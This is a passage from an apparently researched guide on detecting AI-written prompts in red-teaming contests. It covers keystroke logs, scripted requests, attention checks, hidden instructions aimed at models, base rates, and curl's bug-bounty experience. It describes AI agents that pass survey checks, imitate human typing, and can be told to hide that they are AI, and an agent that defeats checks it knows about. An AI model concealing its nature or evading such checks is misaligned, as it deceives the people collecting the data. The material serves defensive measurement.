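| GPT-4 | 42.3% | 53.7% | 20% |

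The raw figures for the newer answers range from 31% to 56%, and the corrected figures range from 20% to 32%. But the corrected figures are valid minimums only if each judge's false positive rate stayed the same across surveys, and at least one judge's didn't. GPT-4 flagged 32% of the answers in a 2023 survey about energy, which is below its average on the 2021 surveys, so the formula would give a negative share of AI use there.

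The signature test's estimate of AI use also depends on its detection rate. The test flagged 2.1% of the newer answers, which would mean about 2% AI use if it detected every AI answer, but about 20% if it detected one in ten. A red-teaming organiser could measure the false-positive and detection rates by having supervised people and several chatbots write prompts for the contest's own scenarios. The chatbots should revise some of their prompts using the target's replies, since testing only first drafts would probably make the detection rate look too high and the estimate of AI use too low.

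## Detecting AI use from how a submission was made

A four-word prompt contains little evidence of who wrote it, but the contest's website may have logged how it was submitted. This process data can show whether someone typed the prompt over two minutes, pasted it or sent it along with 500 others. It can't show where the idea came from, and every pattern that suggests AI use also has an innocent explanation.

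| Record | What may suggest AI use | Innocent explanation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing and pauses | Long, even typing with few corrections | Copying out one's own notes | A chatbot's idea in the person's own words |
| Pastes | A whole prompt arrives at once | Drafting in a text editor, dictating, or reusing an earlier attempt | Text that someone retypes |
| Leaving the window | A switch just before each paste | Checking the rules or looking up a word | Anything on another device |
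| Time to first draft | A long prompt within seconds | Preparing it before the contest | A chatbot's draft that someone edits slowly |
| Revisions after a failed attempt | A complete rewrite in a new style | Giving up on one idea and trying another | Small edits that a chatbot suggested |
| Request timing | Hundreds of requests, or very regular ones | A permitted script, or a limit that makes everyone wait between attempts | AI-written prompts sent by hand |
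| Linked accounts | Several accounts on one network | Flatmates, colleagues or people at the same conference | One person's accounts on different networks |

### Typing and pasting

Keystroke records are best at catching people who paste in a chatbot's whole answer. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, analysed 1,447 sessions in which crowdworkers wrote stories and essays with optional suggestions from GPT-3. They had no real examples of wholesale pasting, so they simulated 400 sessions in which one to three pasted blocks made up 90% to 98% of the text, followed by light editing. A classifier that used pauses, deletions and the size of each burst of text identified nearly all the simulated sessions and wrongly labelled only one of the real sessions as pasted. A simpler rule, which flagged any session with a burst of more than 511 characters, caught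 97% of the simulated sessions but also flagged 1.7% of the real ones.

The detection rates are high partly because the researchers defined the behaviour as a few large pastes and then looked for large pastes. Ordinary AI help was much harder to recognise, and the classifier often confused writers who accepted many suggestions with those who accepted few or none. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a keystroke tool used in three Prolific studies with 928 participants in 2025. According to Davalos and Zhang, this tool also missed writing that mixed human and AI work.

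Short prompts make the problem worse, because pasting one like "Sleeping horse in ketchup", which has 25 characters, could never trigger the 511-character rule. An organiser could lower the cut-off. Keystroke logs from programming students in 2019 seem to support this, since only 0.2% of the logs contained any insertion above 100 characters. But red-teamers have more reason to paste than those students did, because they often reuse their own earlier attempts.

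Typing patterns can sometimes reveal that someone is copying out a finished text, because people who are copying type in long bursts, pause briefly and revise little. Davalos and Zhang cite an experiment that used these differences to tell copied-out essays from original ones with 99% accuracy. A one-line prompt probably has too few keystrokes for this to work.

Pasting is too common to be suspicious by itself. In Xu and Malkin's drone surveys, 30.7% of responses involved at least one copy or paste. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Xu and Malkin therefore checked who had both copied a question and pasted in a long passage. They also flagged anyone who pasted at least once for each open-ended question,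 which could catch people who had given a chatbot a screenshot instead of copied text.

The pasted text itself can be much better evidence. One of Xu and Malkin's participants pasted an answer that included "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from the chatbot's website, and then deleted those words. The researchers could see this only because they had logged what people pasted, which they had disclosed in their consent form. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends a more private approach, logging whether someone typed or pasted but no sensitive content. In red-teaming, a full log would also capture drafts that people chose not to send, some of which might be hateful or personal.

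Organisers can get much of the benefit without storing text, since Davalos and Zhang's classifier needed only the timing and size of changes. They recommend telling people in advance what the log records and letting them see their own. They also advise measuring false positives separately for each group, because people writing in a second language pause differently. Dictation software can insert whole sentences without typing, so organisers should let people declare before the contest starts that they use it.

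### Window switches, speed and revisions

Other records of how someone wrote a prompt are weaker evidence. Xu and Malkin tested a rule that flagged anyone who left the survey page at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. It agreed with their main flags, which relied on pasting and admissions of AI use, for 79.9% of participants. But a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed for 77%, because the main flags covered only 46 of the 199 participants. Red-teamers have even more reasons to leave the page, such as consulting their notes or a dictionary. Counting mouse clicks didn't help either, since suspected AI users averaged 72 clicks and everyone else averaged 69.

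Speed is also ambiguous. If a 300-word prompt arrives ten seconds after a scenario opens, the red-teamer can't have typed it in that time, but may have written it for an earlier scenario. A slow start doesn't prove that a person wrote the prompt, since the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI were, if anything, slower than the others.

The way someone revises a failed prompt may not show whether they wrote it, even though a prompt's writer should know which part to change. The writers in Davalos and Zhang's data deleted 7.2% of the characters that GPT-3 had contributed and 9.6% of their own, a small difference. In a second dataset, only about 14% of the code suggestions that programmers accepted stayed fully intact. Programmers may revise more because they can run code and see it fail, whereas writers can't test an essay this way. Red-teamers can also test their prompts, so they may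 heavily rework a chatbot's draft and leave a history that looks like ordinary human revision. No known study has tested this.

### Request patterns on Crucible

Process data is better at detecting scripts than at detecting AI writing. Mulla and colleagues looked for scripts in 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges, made between February 2024 and March 2025. They weren't trying to catch cheats. Crucible allowed automation and even supplied sample code, and the researchers wanted to know how well it worked. They classified the attempts in several steps:

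1. They grouped each user's attempts on a challenge into sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than five minutes. This gave 19,823 sessions.
2. They applied simple rules to the clearest cases. A session was automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within any minute, and manual if it had 10 or fewer. The rules labelled 7,603 sessions, and the researchers reviewed 159 by hand.
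3. They trained a classifier to extend these labels to other sessions. The number of requests influenced it most, followed by the variety of network addresses and the regularity of the timing.
4. They gave the sessions that the classifier found suspicious to two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, which judged the prompts as well as the statistics.
5. They counted a session as automated if either model did.

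The result was 868 automated sessions, or 4.38% of the total. This is a reasonable rough estimate, but the two judges disagreed a lot. Claude flagged 580 sessions and GPT-4o flagged 881, so they agreed on at most two-thirds of the sessions that either one flagged. The final count is also slightly too low for the rule in the last step, since GPT-4o alone flagged 13 more sessions. Mulla and colleagues don't explain the difference.

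They don't report a detection rate or a false positive rate either, though they think they probably mislabelled some manual sessions as automated. The 159 sessions they reviewed by hand are less than 1% of the total. A random sample of that size would contain only about seven automated sessions, too few to measure how many the method misses.

Automated cases succeeded more often than manual ones (69.5% against 47.6%), but the automated rate depends on how the researchers sorted the cases. They counted a user's work on a challenge as automated if any session was automated, which gave 347 automated cases. The success rate was 76.9% when every session was automated and 63.1% when users combined scripts with manual work.

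This comparison is hard to interpret because the number of requests helped determine which group a case belonged to. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Someone who tried three prompts and left counted as a manual failure, so the manual group contains many people who barely tried. The labels can also favour the manual group, since someone who succeeded on the second prompt counted as a manual success. In mixed cases, the winning prompt may have come from a session the user typed by hand.

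The mix of challenges seems to have made little difference to how automated and manual success rates compare. The researchers suggest that people are more likely to automate hard challenges, which would make automation look less effective than it is. But if the automated cases had matched the manual success rate on each challenge, about 48% of them would have ended in a solution, almost the same as the actual manual rate. Users with scripts therefore tended to do better on the same challenges, but perhaps only because they kept trying. Comparing people who made similar numbers of attempts would help show whether persistence explains the difference.

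Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Few people would write a script for a challenge they could solve by hand in a minute or two, so the difference doesn't show that working by hand is more efficient.

The method detects scripted sending rather than AI writing, which is its main weakness for an organiser worried about AI-written prompts. It classifies a person who pastes in ten chatbot prompts one at a time as manual. The method would be more useful in Gray Swan's Proving Ground, which bans scripts but not AI writing.

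### Linked accounts

Organisers may also want to know whether several accounts belong to one person, since this affects prizes and the independence of the findings. Network addresses are the easiest records to check but unreliable. Official events such as the Black Hat security conference used Crucible, and people who share a connection at a conference may appear under the same address. One person can also appear under several addresses by switching from Wi-Fi to a mobile network.

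Typing rhythm is more specific to the individual. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) describes a classifier that used keystroke patterns to recognise people who had written more than one test essay. Its equal error rate was 4.7%, meaning that at one cut-off it wrongly matched 4.7% of essay pairs by different people and missed 4.7% of pairs by the same person. At that rate, comparing every pair of people in a contest with 464 participants would produce about 5,000 false matches. The method could support other evidence that two particular accounts belong to the same person, but it would be a poor way to search all participants.

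Recording typing also creates a privacy risk, because a log that can link two contest accounts might also link a pseudonymous red-teamer to typing records from another site. Organizers shouldn't treat consent to record typing for one purpose as consent to identify people this way.

Even a correctly identified account may not belong to the person using it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Leib Litman found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs on Facebook. He also found that some apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English. A red-teaming organiser who recruits in many languages should be particularly careful about treating odd English as a sign of automation.

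### Attention checks and AI agents

Survey researchers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch careless people and simple bots. Capable agents pass them easily. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent from OpenAI's o4-mini and gave it 20 attention checks 300 times each. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

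The agent also passed most tests designed to expose a machine. One question included instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. Another kind of test, the "reverse shibboleth", uses a task that is easy for a model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. The agent declined 97.7% of these tasks, as a person might. It also imitated human reading speeds and typing, so checks on behaviour can fail too.

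In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey is much easier than staying undetected on a survey platform. Prolific and similar companies check devices, keep a history for each account and look for unusual patterns across many surveys, and Westwood didn't test his agent against these measures. The critics also distinguish a person who gets help with an answer from an agent that does everything. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound. The platforms' measures are less reassuring for an open contest that anyone can join with a new account.

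The best independent test of these methods is *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026). It tried 12 checks on AI agents and on 211 people whom research assistants surveyed in person. Five checks rarely flagged the people but often caught the agents: typing patterns, a multi-part reverse shibboleth, two hidden instructions and Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks.

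| Who completed the survey | Failed the typing check | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific participants | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Mechanical Turk participants | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT Atlas with human help | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Expert-built agents, checks unknown to the experts | 100% | 100% |
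| Expert-built agent, checks known to the expert | 0% | 0% (four checks) |

These results are much more encouraging than Westwood's, particularly for the typing check. None of the 211 people failed it, so its false positive rate for similar people is probably below about 1.4%. Some other checks flagged more than 16% of the people, so an organiser who hadn't tested the checks on known humans could have mistaken a hard question for widespread AI use.

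The agent built with full knowledge of the checks took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that using such an agent on surveys would make no financial sense. It could make sense in a contest with a $10,000 prize. They also note that their checks may miss people who use a model to improve their own answers, which is probably more common in red-teaming than handing it the whole task.

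Platforms have developed their own checks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific's authenticity check caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of 124 completed by people. With samples this small, the true miss and false positive rates could each still be about 2%. In data from 12 survey companies, the check flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses, compared with around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were worse than those from chatbots, which suggests that many came from old-fashioned scripts. Prolific funded the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool.

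### Instructions that only a model should see

Organisers can hide an instruction on a web page, for example in transparent text, so that only a program reading the page detects it. If the instruction is to mention a violin, and someone submits a prompt about a sleeping horse that includes one, a model probably read the page.

Two of Zhang and colleagues' five effective checks used hidden instructions. The first told models to pick an unlikely option. Adding it raised the share of Prolific participants who had failed at least one check from 2.5% to 6.0%, while the share among people surveyed in person rose only from 1.4% to 1.9%. Hidden instructions can therefore catch cases that typing checks miss, though some of the extra Prolific flags may be errors. Rilla and colleagues warn that advanced agents may notice and ignore these instructions.

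Instructions hidden in a page to detect AI use are harder to use fairly in red-teaming. Someone who inspects the page's code may find them and follow them, thinking they are part of the puzzle, especially in a contest about prompt injection. A screen reader may also read them aloud to a blind participant. Organisers should test the page with screen readers first, and they can say in the consent form that the page contains checks for AI use without revealing where they are.

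### Blocking browser agents and flagging copied text

Organisers can also use bot-protection services to block known agents, but Rilla and colleagues note that agents running on a person's own computer may get past these services, and that some agents hand control back to their user when they meet a barrier. If organisers block agents, they also learn little about how many people would otherwise have used one, and they could exclude someone who relies on an agent because of a disability.

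Asking people not to use AI stops some agents from completing a survey. When Xu and Malkin's survey included this request, Anthropic's Claude agent refused to complete it in all 30 trials, while Perplexity's agent completed it seven times. Across all versions of the survey, the two agents completed 63 trials and disclosed using AI in 61 of them. Westwood's agent shows that a user can instruct a model to hide that it is an AI, so asking about AI use mainly catches people who haven't given that instruction.

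Of the two commercial agents, Perplexity's triggered paste events when it filled in forms, while Claude's entered text without triggering any keyboard or paste events. Missing keystrokes are therefore a useful clue, but dictation or other assistive software might produce the same pattern.

Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, combined several of these measures in a study that paid Prolific workers to judge how distressed the writers of Reddit posts were. They banned AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied a post. Workers flagged during the practice round couldn't continue, and the researchers discarded any later judgments flagged for copying. They report that screening flagged 38% of the people who started the study.

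This share is far too high to treat as a measure of AI use. Aquilina and colleagues don't report a false positive rate, and people may copy a passage to look up a phrase or keep a note. Their workers only chose labels, so the researchers couldn't require a matching paste as Xu and Malkin did. Copying is even more common in red-teaming, where people save the target's replies and reuse parts of earlier prompts. A contest that removed everyone who copied text could lose many of its most methodical participants.

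Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort. It would show a chatbot open in another window and could clear someone who had drafted a prompt in a text editor. But it would also capture private messages and anything else on the screen, and it would miss anything the person did on a phone. Screen recording is easier to justify for a small group of paid volunteers helping to measure a detector's error rates than for everyone in a public contest.

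## Deciding what to do with a flagged submission

How far an organiser should trust a flag depends on the base rate as well as on the test's own error rates.

### How often a flag is right

A hypothetical test catches 80% of AI-written submissions and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 submissions at two base rates.

| | A fifth are AI-written | A twentieth are AI-written |
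|---|---|---|
| AI-written submissions | 200 | 50 |
| Honest submissions | 800 | 950 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 40 |
| False flags | 40 | 47.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 46% |

The test is equally good in both contests. The second simply has fewer AI-written submissions to find and more honest ones to misjudge.

A second signal can help a lot if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would also flag 32 of the 40 correctly flagged submissions in the second contest and only about 2 of the falsely flagged ones, so 93% of the submissions flagged by both signals would be correctly flagged.

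But errors often have a common cause. Someone who writes English as a second language may draft in a text editor, look up a few words and paste in the result. Her plain, careful wording triggers the detector and her pasting triggers the process check, though both come from the same habit. If the second check flags half of the honest people the first one wrongly flagged, 32 of the double flags are correct and about 24 are false, so only 57% are right. A reviewer should ask what innocent explanation could produce each signal, and count signals with the same explanation as roughly one.

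### One prompt, from flag to appeal

Imagine an image contest with cash prizes. The rules let people brainstorm and translate with a language model but not have one draft their prompts. A participant in Lagos enters "a horse asleep in spilled hibiscus tea". The organiser's software flags the prompt because it resembles what chatbots write when given the same task, and because she pasted it in whole. A reviewer then works through these steps:

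1. **Rerun the prompt.** The reviewer runs it ten times on the same version of the model, and judges who don't know about the flag look at the pictures. Four seem to show a horse lying in blood, so the fault is real. Fewer runs could have missed it, since a prompt that works 40% of the time fails three times in a row in 22% of cases.
2. **Look for earlier matches.** Another participant entered "sleeping horse in ketchup" nine days before. Both prompts use a red liquid that looks like blood, but they share no odd detail that would suggest copying.
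3. **Check the process data.** She tried five other versions over twenty minutes, changing the animal or the drink, and pasted in every one. She was clearly working in another window, which could have held a text editor, a translator or a chatbot.
4. **Apply the rule in force.** The reviewer uses the rule that applied on the day she submitted. It allows translation, so the case depends on whether a model translated her sentence or wrote it.
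5. **Ask her.** The message names the prompt, explains both flags and asks how she wrote it. She replies that she wrote it in Yoruba and had a chatbot translate it, and she sends the original. When the reviewer has the same chatbot translate it again, the English is nearly identical. She could have produced the Yoruba afterwards, but her account fits the log and nothing contradicts it.
6. **Decide, and give reasons.** The reviewer finds no violation and tells her why.
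7. **Allow an appeal.** If the decision had gone against her, someone who hadn't made it would have looked at the case again.

The review involves four decisions, which depend on different evidence:

| Decision | What it depends on | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fault valid? | Reruns and judges who don't know about the flag | Yes |
| Is it new? | Earlier entries and public collections | New wording, known strategy |
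| Does the organiser pay her? | The rules, and evidence that she broke them | Yes, at the rate for a known strategy |
| How does the organiser use the data? | The purpose of the dataset | Keep it, with a note about the translation |

A single "accept" or "reject" would mix up these decisions. If she had admitted that a chatbot drafted the prompt, the organiser could have refused her the prize, but the developer would still have had a fault to fix. The decisions also need different standards of proof, because an organiser can correct a dataset note at any time but may be unable to recover a prize already given to someone else.

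Existing appeals processes may cover grading decisions but not accusations of rule-breaking. In its DEF CON contest, Gray Swan let participants appeal if they thought the automatic grader had wrongly rejected a successful attack. Staff and invited security experts reviewed these cases after the event, and their decision was final. The rules didn't describe any way to appeal an accusation of breaking the ban on bots.

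### What to do with the data

Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI use, most (56.8%) excluded the suspect answers, 27.3% kept them with a label, 25.0% set them aside for separate analysis and 13.6% kept them without any special treatment. The figures add up to more than 100% because people could choose several options.

Deleting flagged submissions is easy, but it discards a lot of honest work when few submissions are AI-written. In the contest where a twentieth of submissions are AI-written, deleting every flagged item would remove 40 AI-written submissions and about 47 honest ones, and leave 10 AI-written ones. The deleted honest submissions could also come mostly from people who write in a second language. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that most AI datasets, including those for red-teaming, already rely on English prompts and so miss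 harms that speakers of other languages experience. Deleting these people's work would widen that gap.

The best treatment depends on what the data are for:

| Purpose | Treatment of flagged prompts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults | Keep every prompt that works | The fault is real whoever wrote the prompt |
| Estimating a failure rate | Down-weight them, or give a separate rate | Prompts from one source tend to succeed or fail together |
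| Training a filter | Keep them with a label, and limit near-duplicates | They show real attacks but may add little variety |
| Building a benchmark | Delete those with a public match, and label the rest | Developers may already have trained on public prompts |
| Studying how people attack models | Analyse them separately | Their authorship affects the answer |

Labelling a flagged submission is the safest default because later users can still delete or down-weight it. The label should record the evidence, such as "pasted whole; participant reports translation", because "AI-generated" alone would be wrong more than half the time in the second contest.

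The same uncertainty affects weights. The earlier calculation gave each prompt known to come from a shared assistant about a sixteenth of the normal weight. When only 46% of flags are right, a rough average over right and wrong flags gives a flagged prompt about 0.57 of the normal weight.

Velutharambath and colleagues recommend reporting exclusion criteria and comparing results before and after filtering. For example, if 100 of 1,000 submissions succeed, and 26 of those successes are among 88 flagged submissions, the success rate is 10% with the flagged submissions and 8.1% without them. If both figures lead to the same conclusion, the organiser doesn't need to determine who wrote each prompt.

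### The cost of review: curl's experience

A full review might take an hour, so an organiser has time to do one for a prize winner but not for every entry. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, have faced this problem on a much larger scale. They started a bug bounty in 2019 and later received large numbers of AI-written reports.

In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that seven maintainers were receiving three or four security reports a week. Assessing one took between a few hours and several days and usually involved several people. Most reports turned out not to describe a security problem. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include an AI-written report that named a function that didn't exist and described a crash that never happened. The share of reports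 that the team confirmed had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5% by January 2026, according to the Russian news article *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026).

The curl maintainers first tried ending cash rewards for reports. daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that these would stop at the end of January. The team also left HackerOne, the platform that had handled the reports, but daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026) called leaving a mistake, and the team returned in March without restoring the rewards.

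The quality of the reports then improved, but the end of the bounty may not have been the reason. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, puts the confirmed share back at about 15–16%, even though the number of reports had doubled again, so removing the money didn't keep the volume down. When someone asked what had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

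By October, AI use no longer helped separate good reports from bad ones. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that invented reports had practically disappeared since spring, while every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent. Rejecting AI-assisted reports would have meant rejecting all of them, including those that described real vulnerabilities.

The problem is now the volume of reports. The team took none in July, then received about ten a day during one stretch of October, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each took three hours to assess, that would be full-time work for about four people. Some are duplicates, because several people run the same tools. Others depend on strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Red-teaming organisers can expect duplicates too, as well as prompts that work only in situations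 no real user would meet.

The newer measures try to reduce or share the work, whoever or whatever wrote the report:

- In curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the maintainers ask people to explain a problem briefly "in your own human voice" and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations.
- They let each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at a time, with or without AI.
- Since 26 October, they have handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg says that more than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws.

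A red-teaming organiser could easily adopt the first two by asking for a two-sentence explanation of each attack and limiting how many entries a person can have waiting for review. Handling reports in public would suit a contest less well, since other participants could copy the attacks. Contests have an advantage over curl because a program can rerun a prompt and give a first verdict in seconds. People can then spend their time on appeals, prize winners and claims to have found something new.

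### Crediting what an AI baseline missed

Organisers could avoid many disputes about authorship by paying mainly for faults that AI doesn't find on its own. Before the contest opens, they would have several models attack the same scenarios on a fixed budget and revise their attempts. Reviewers would confirm the successful attacks and sort them by fault. Participants would then earn full credit for valid faults the models missed and little for those they found.

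For example, the baseline might find 30 faults and the crowd 50, with 22 in common, so the crowd has added 28. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's first drafts will probably rediscover some of the 22, while a person who uses a chatbot to develop an unusual idea may find one of the 28 and deserves credit for it.

In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg describes signing curl up for a free Anthropic service that scans open-source software with AI. The first scan flagged 45 possible vulnerabilities. Stenberg thinks other people with capable AI tools would probably have found and reported them separately, so the scan may have saved the team from some duplicate reports.

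Reviewers have to check the baseline's findings as well. The curl team confirmed only five of the 45 as vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers another 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining one was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. If a contest treated unconfirmed claims like these as already found, it could deny people credit for real discoveries.

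The baseline will also find more faults with a bigger budget, so the organiser should finalise it before the contest starts. Publishing a hash of the list of faults would let participants check later that nobody had added to it. Participants can't know in advance what the baseline found, so a small payment for rediscovering a fault seems fair.

Research on crowdsourced labels gives this idea some support. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, score workers on what their answers contain beyond an AI's answers. They adapt peer prediction, which judges workers by comparing them with each other when nobody knows the right answer. For a yes-or-no question, a worker's score is

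$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree on the same item}) - P(\text{agree on different items})$$

where the comparison covers only items to which the AI gave the same answer. Consider the online comments that an AI has labelled toxic. Two careful workers might each call half of them toxic and agree with each other on 80%. If their answers to two different comments match 50% of the time by chance, each worker scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. A worker who copies the AI says "toxic" every time, matches a careful worker on half of the comments either way, and scores 0.

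The researchers tested this on labels for 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, replacing some of the real workers with simulated cheaters. When some of the cheaters copied GPT-4, the method separated cheaters from real workers with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.94, compared with 0.70 to 0.92 for a version that ignored the AI's answers. An older statistical method did better when cheaters copied GPT-3.5 on the chatbot comparisons, scoring 0.96 against the new method's 0.91. The simulated cheaters were simple, and the method gives much weaker protection against someone who works out an answer and then blends it with the AI's.

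The evidence for free text is even weaker. In an extension, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 turn reviews of 500 research papers into lists of 19 scores. They removed the part of each list that pointed in the same direction as an AI-written review's scores, then measured how similar the remainders were. This worked better than comparing the full lists, but the cheaters were again simulated, and the researchers say their theoretical guarantees don't apply. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) instead uses a language model to estimate how well one person's text predicts another's. One version accounts for a shared synopsis, which an organiser could perhaps replace with an AI-written answer.

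Both methods reward agreement with other people, which is a poor fit for red-teaming. A participant who finds a fault nobody else noticed would get little credit, although organisers want those findings most. Organisers don't need agreement to establish that a prompt works, because a reviewer can run it. For submitted prompts, the useful part of this research is therefore subtracting what an AI already supplies. The full method would suit the raters who judge whether attacks succeeded, since they choose from fixed labels.

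### Avoiding harm to honest workers

Researchers often punish suspected AI users on weak evidence. Of the 44 researchers surveyed, 17 (38.6%) rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers. Seven (15.9%) withheld payment, seven reported or flagged workers on the platform, and seven confronted them. Thirteen (29.5%) took no action. Nobody knows how many of the punished workers were innocent, and Velutharambath and colleagues warn against penalising people on unreliable signals.

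On Mechanical Turk, a worker whose task is rejected loses the fee and also gets a lower approval rating, which many employers use to decide who can take their tasks. Small error rates also add up for people who do this work regularly. Someone who completes 200 honest tasks, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, has an 87% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. If the chance per task is 0.1%, the overall chance is still 18%.

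Withholding payment is rarely worthwhile for fixed-fee work. Anthropic's crowd task paid about $1.70 per conversation. At that rate, refusing to pay for every flagged submission in the contest with the lower base rate would save about $149, with $81 of it owed to honest people. Twenty minutes of a reviewer's time would probably cost more than each disputed fee. The organiser should normally pay for any submission that meets the task's requirements and decide separately what to do with the data.

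Larger penalties justify a proper review and need stronger evidence. If *p* is the probability that someone broke the rule, *h* the harm of punishing an innocent person and *b* the benefit of punishing a guilty one, a penalty is worthwhile only when

$$p > \frac{h}{h+b}$$

An organiser who considers the harm ten times as large as the benefit needs *p* to be above 91%. A single flag doesn't raise *p* that high at either base rate in the first table. Two independent flags raise it to 93%, which is just enough, but two flags with a common cause raise it to only 57%.

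Organisers should also keep accusations private, because they usually can't check who wrote a sentence. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a warning from the project to people who sent worthless reports: "We will ban you and ridicule you in public". But the curl team could check whether a reported function existed.

The project's newer review process is a better model. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Stenberg explains that each public report gets one label while it awaits the team's assessment and another giving the outcome. The team can reassess a finding of "no vulnerability" if someone makes a convincing argument against it. A contest could use similar labels privately, show the accused person the evidence and have a different reviewer hear the appeal.

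The organiser can measure how often reviewers accuse innocent people by seeding the review queue with prompts that participants wrote under supervision. Successful appeals are a less complete measure. If 100 workers lose their fee and ten win an appeal, at least ten of the decisions were probably wrong, but the real number could be much higher because few people will spend an hour appealing to recover $1.70.
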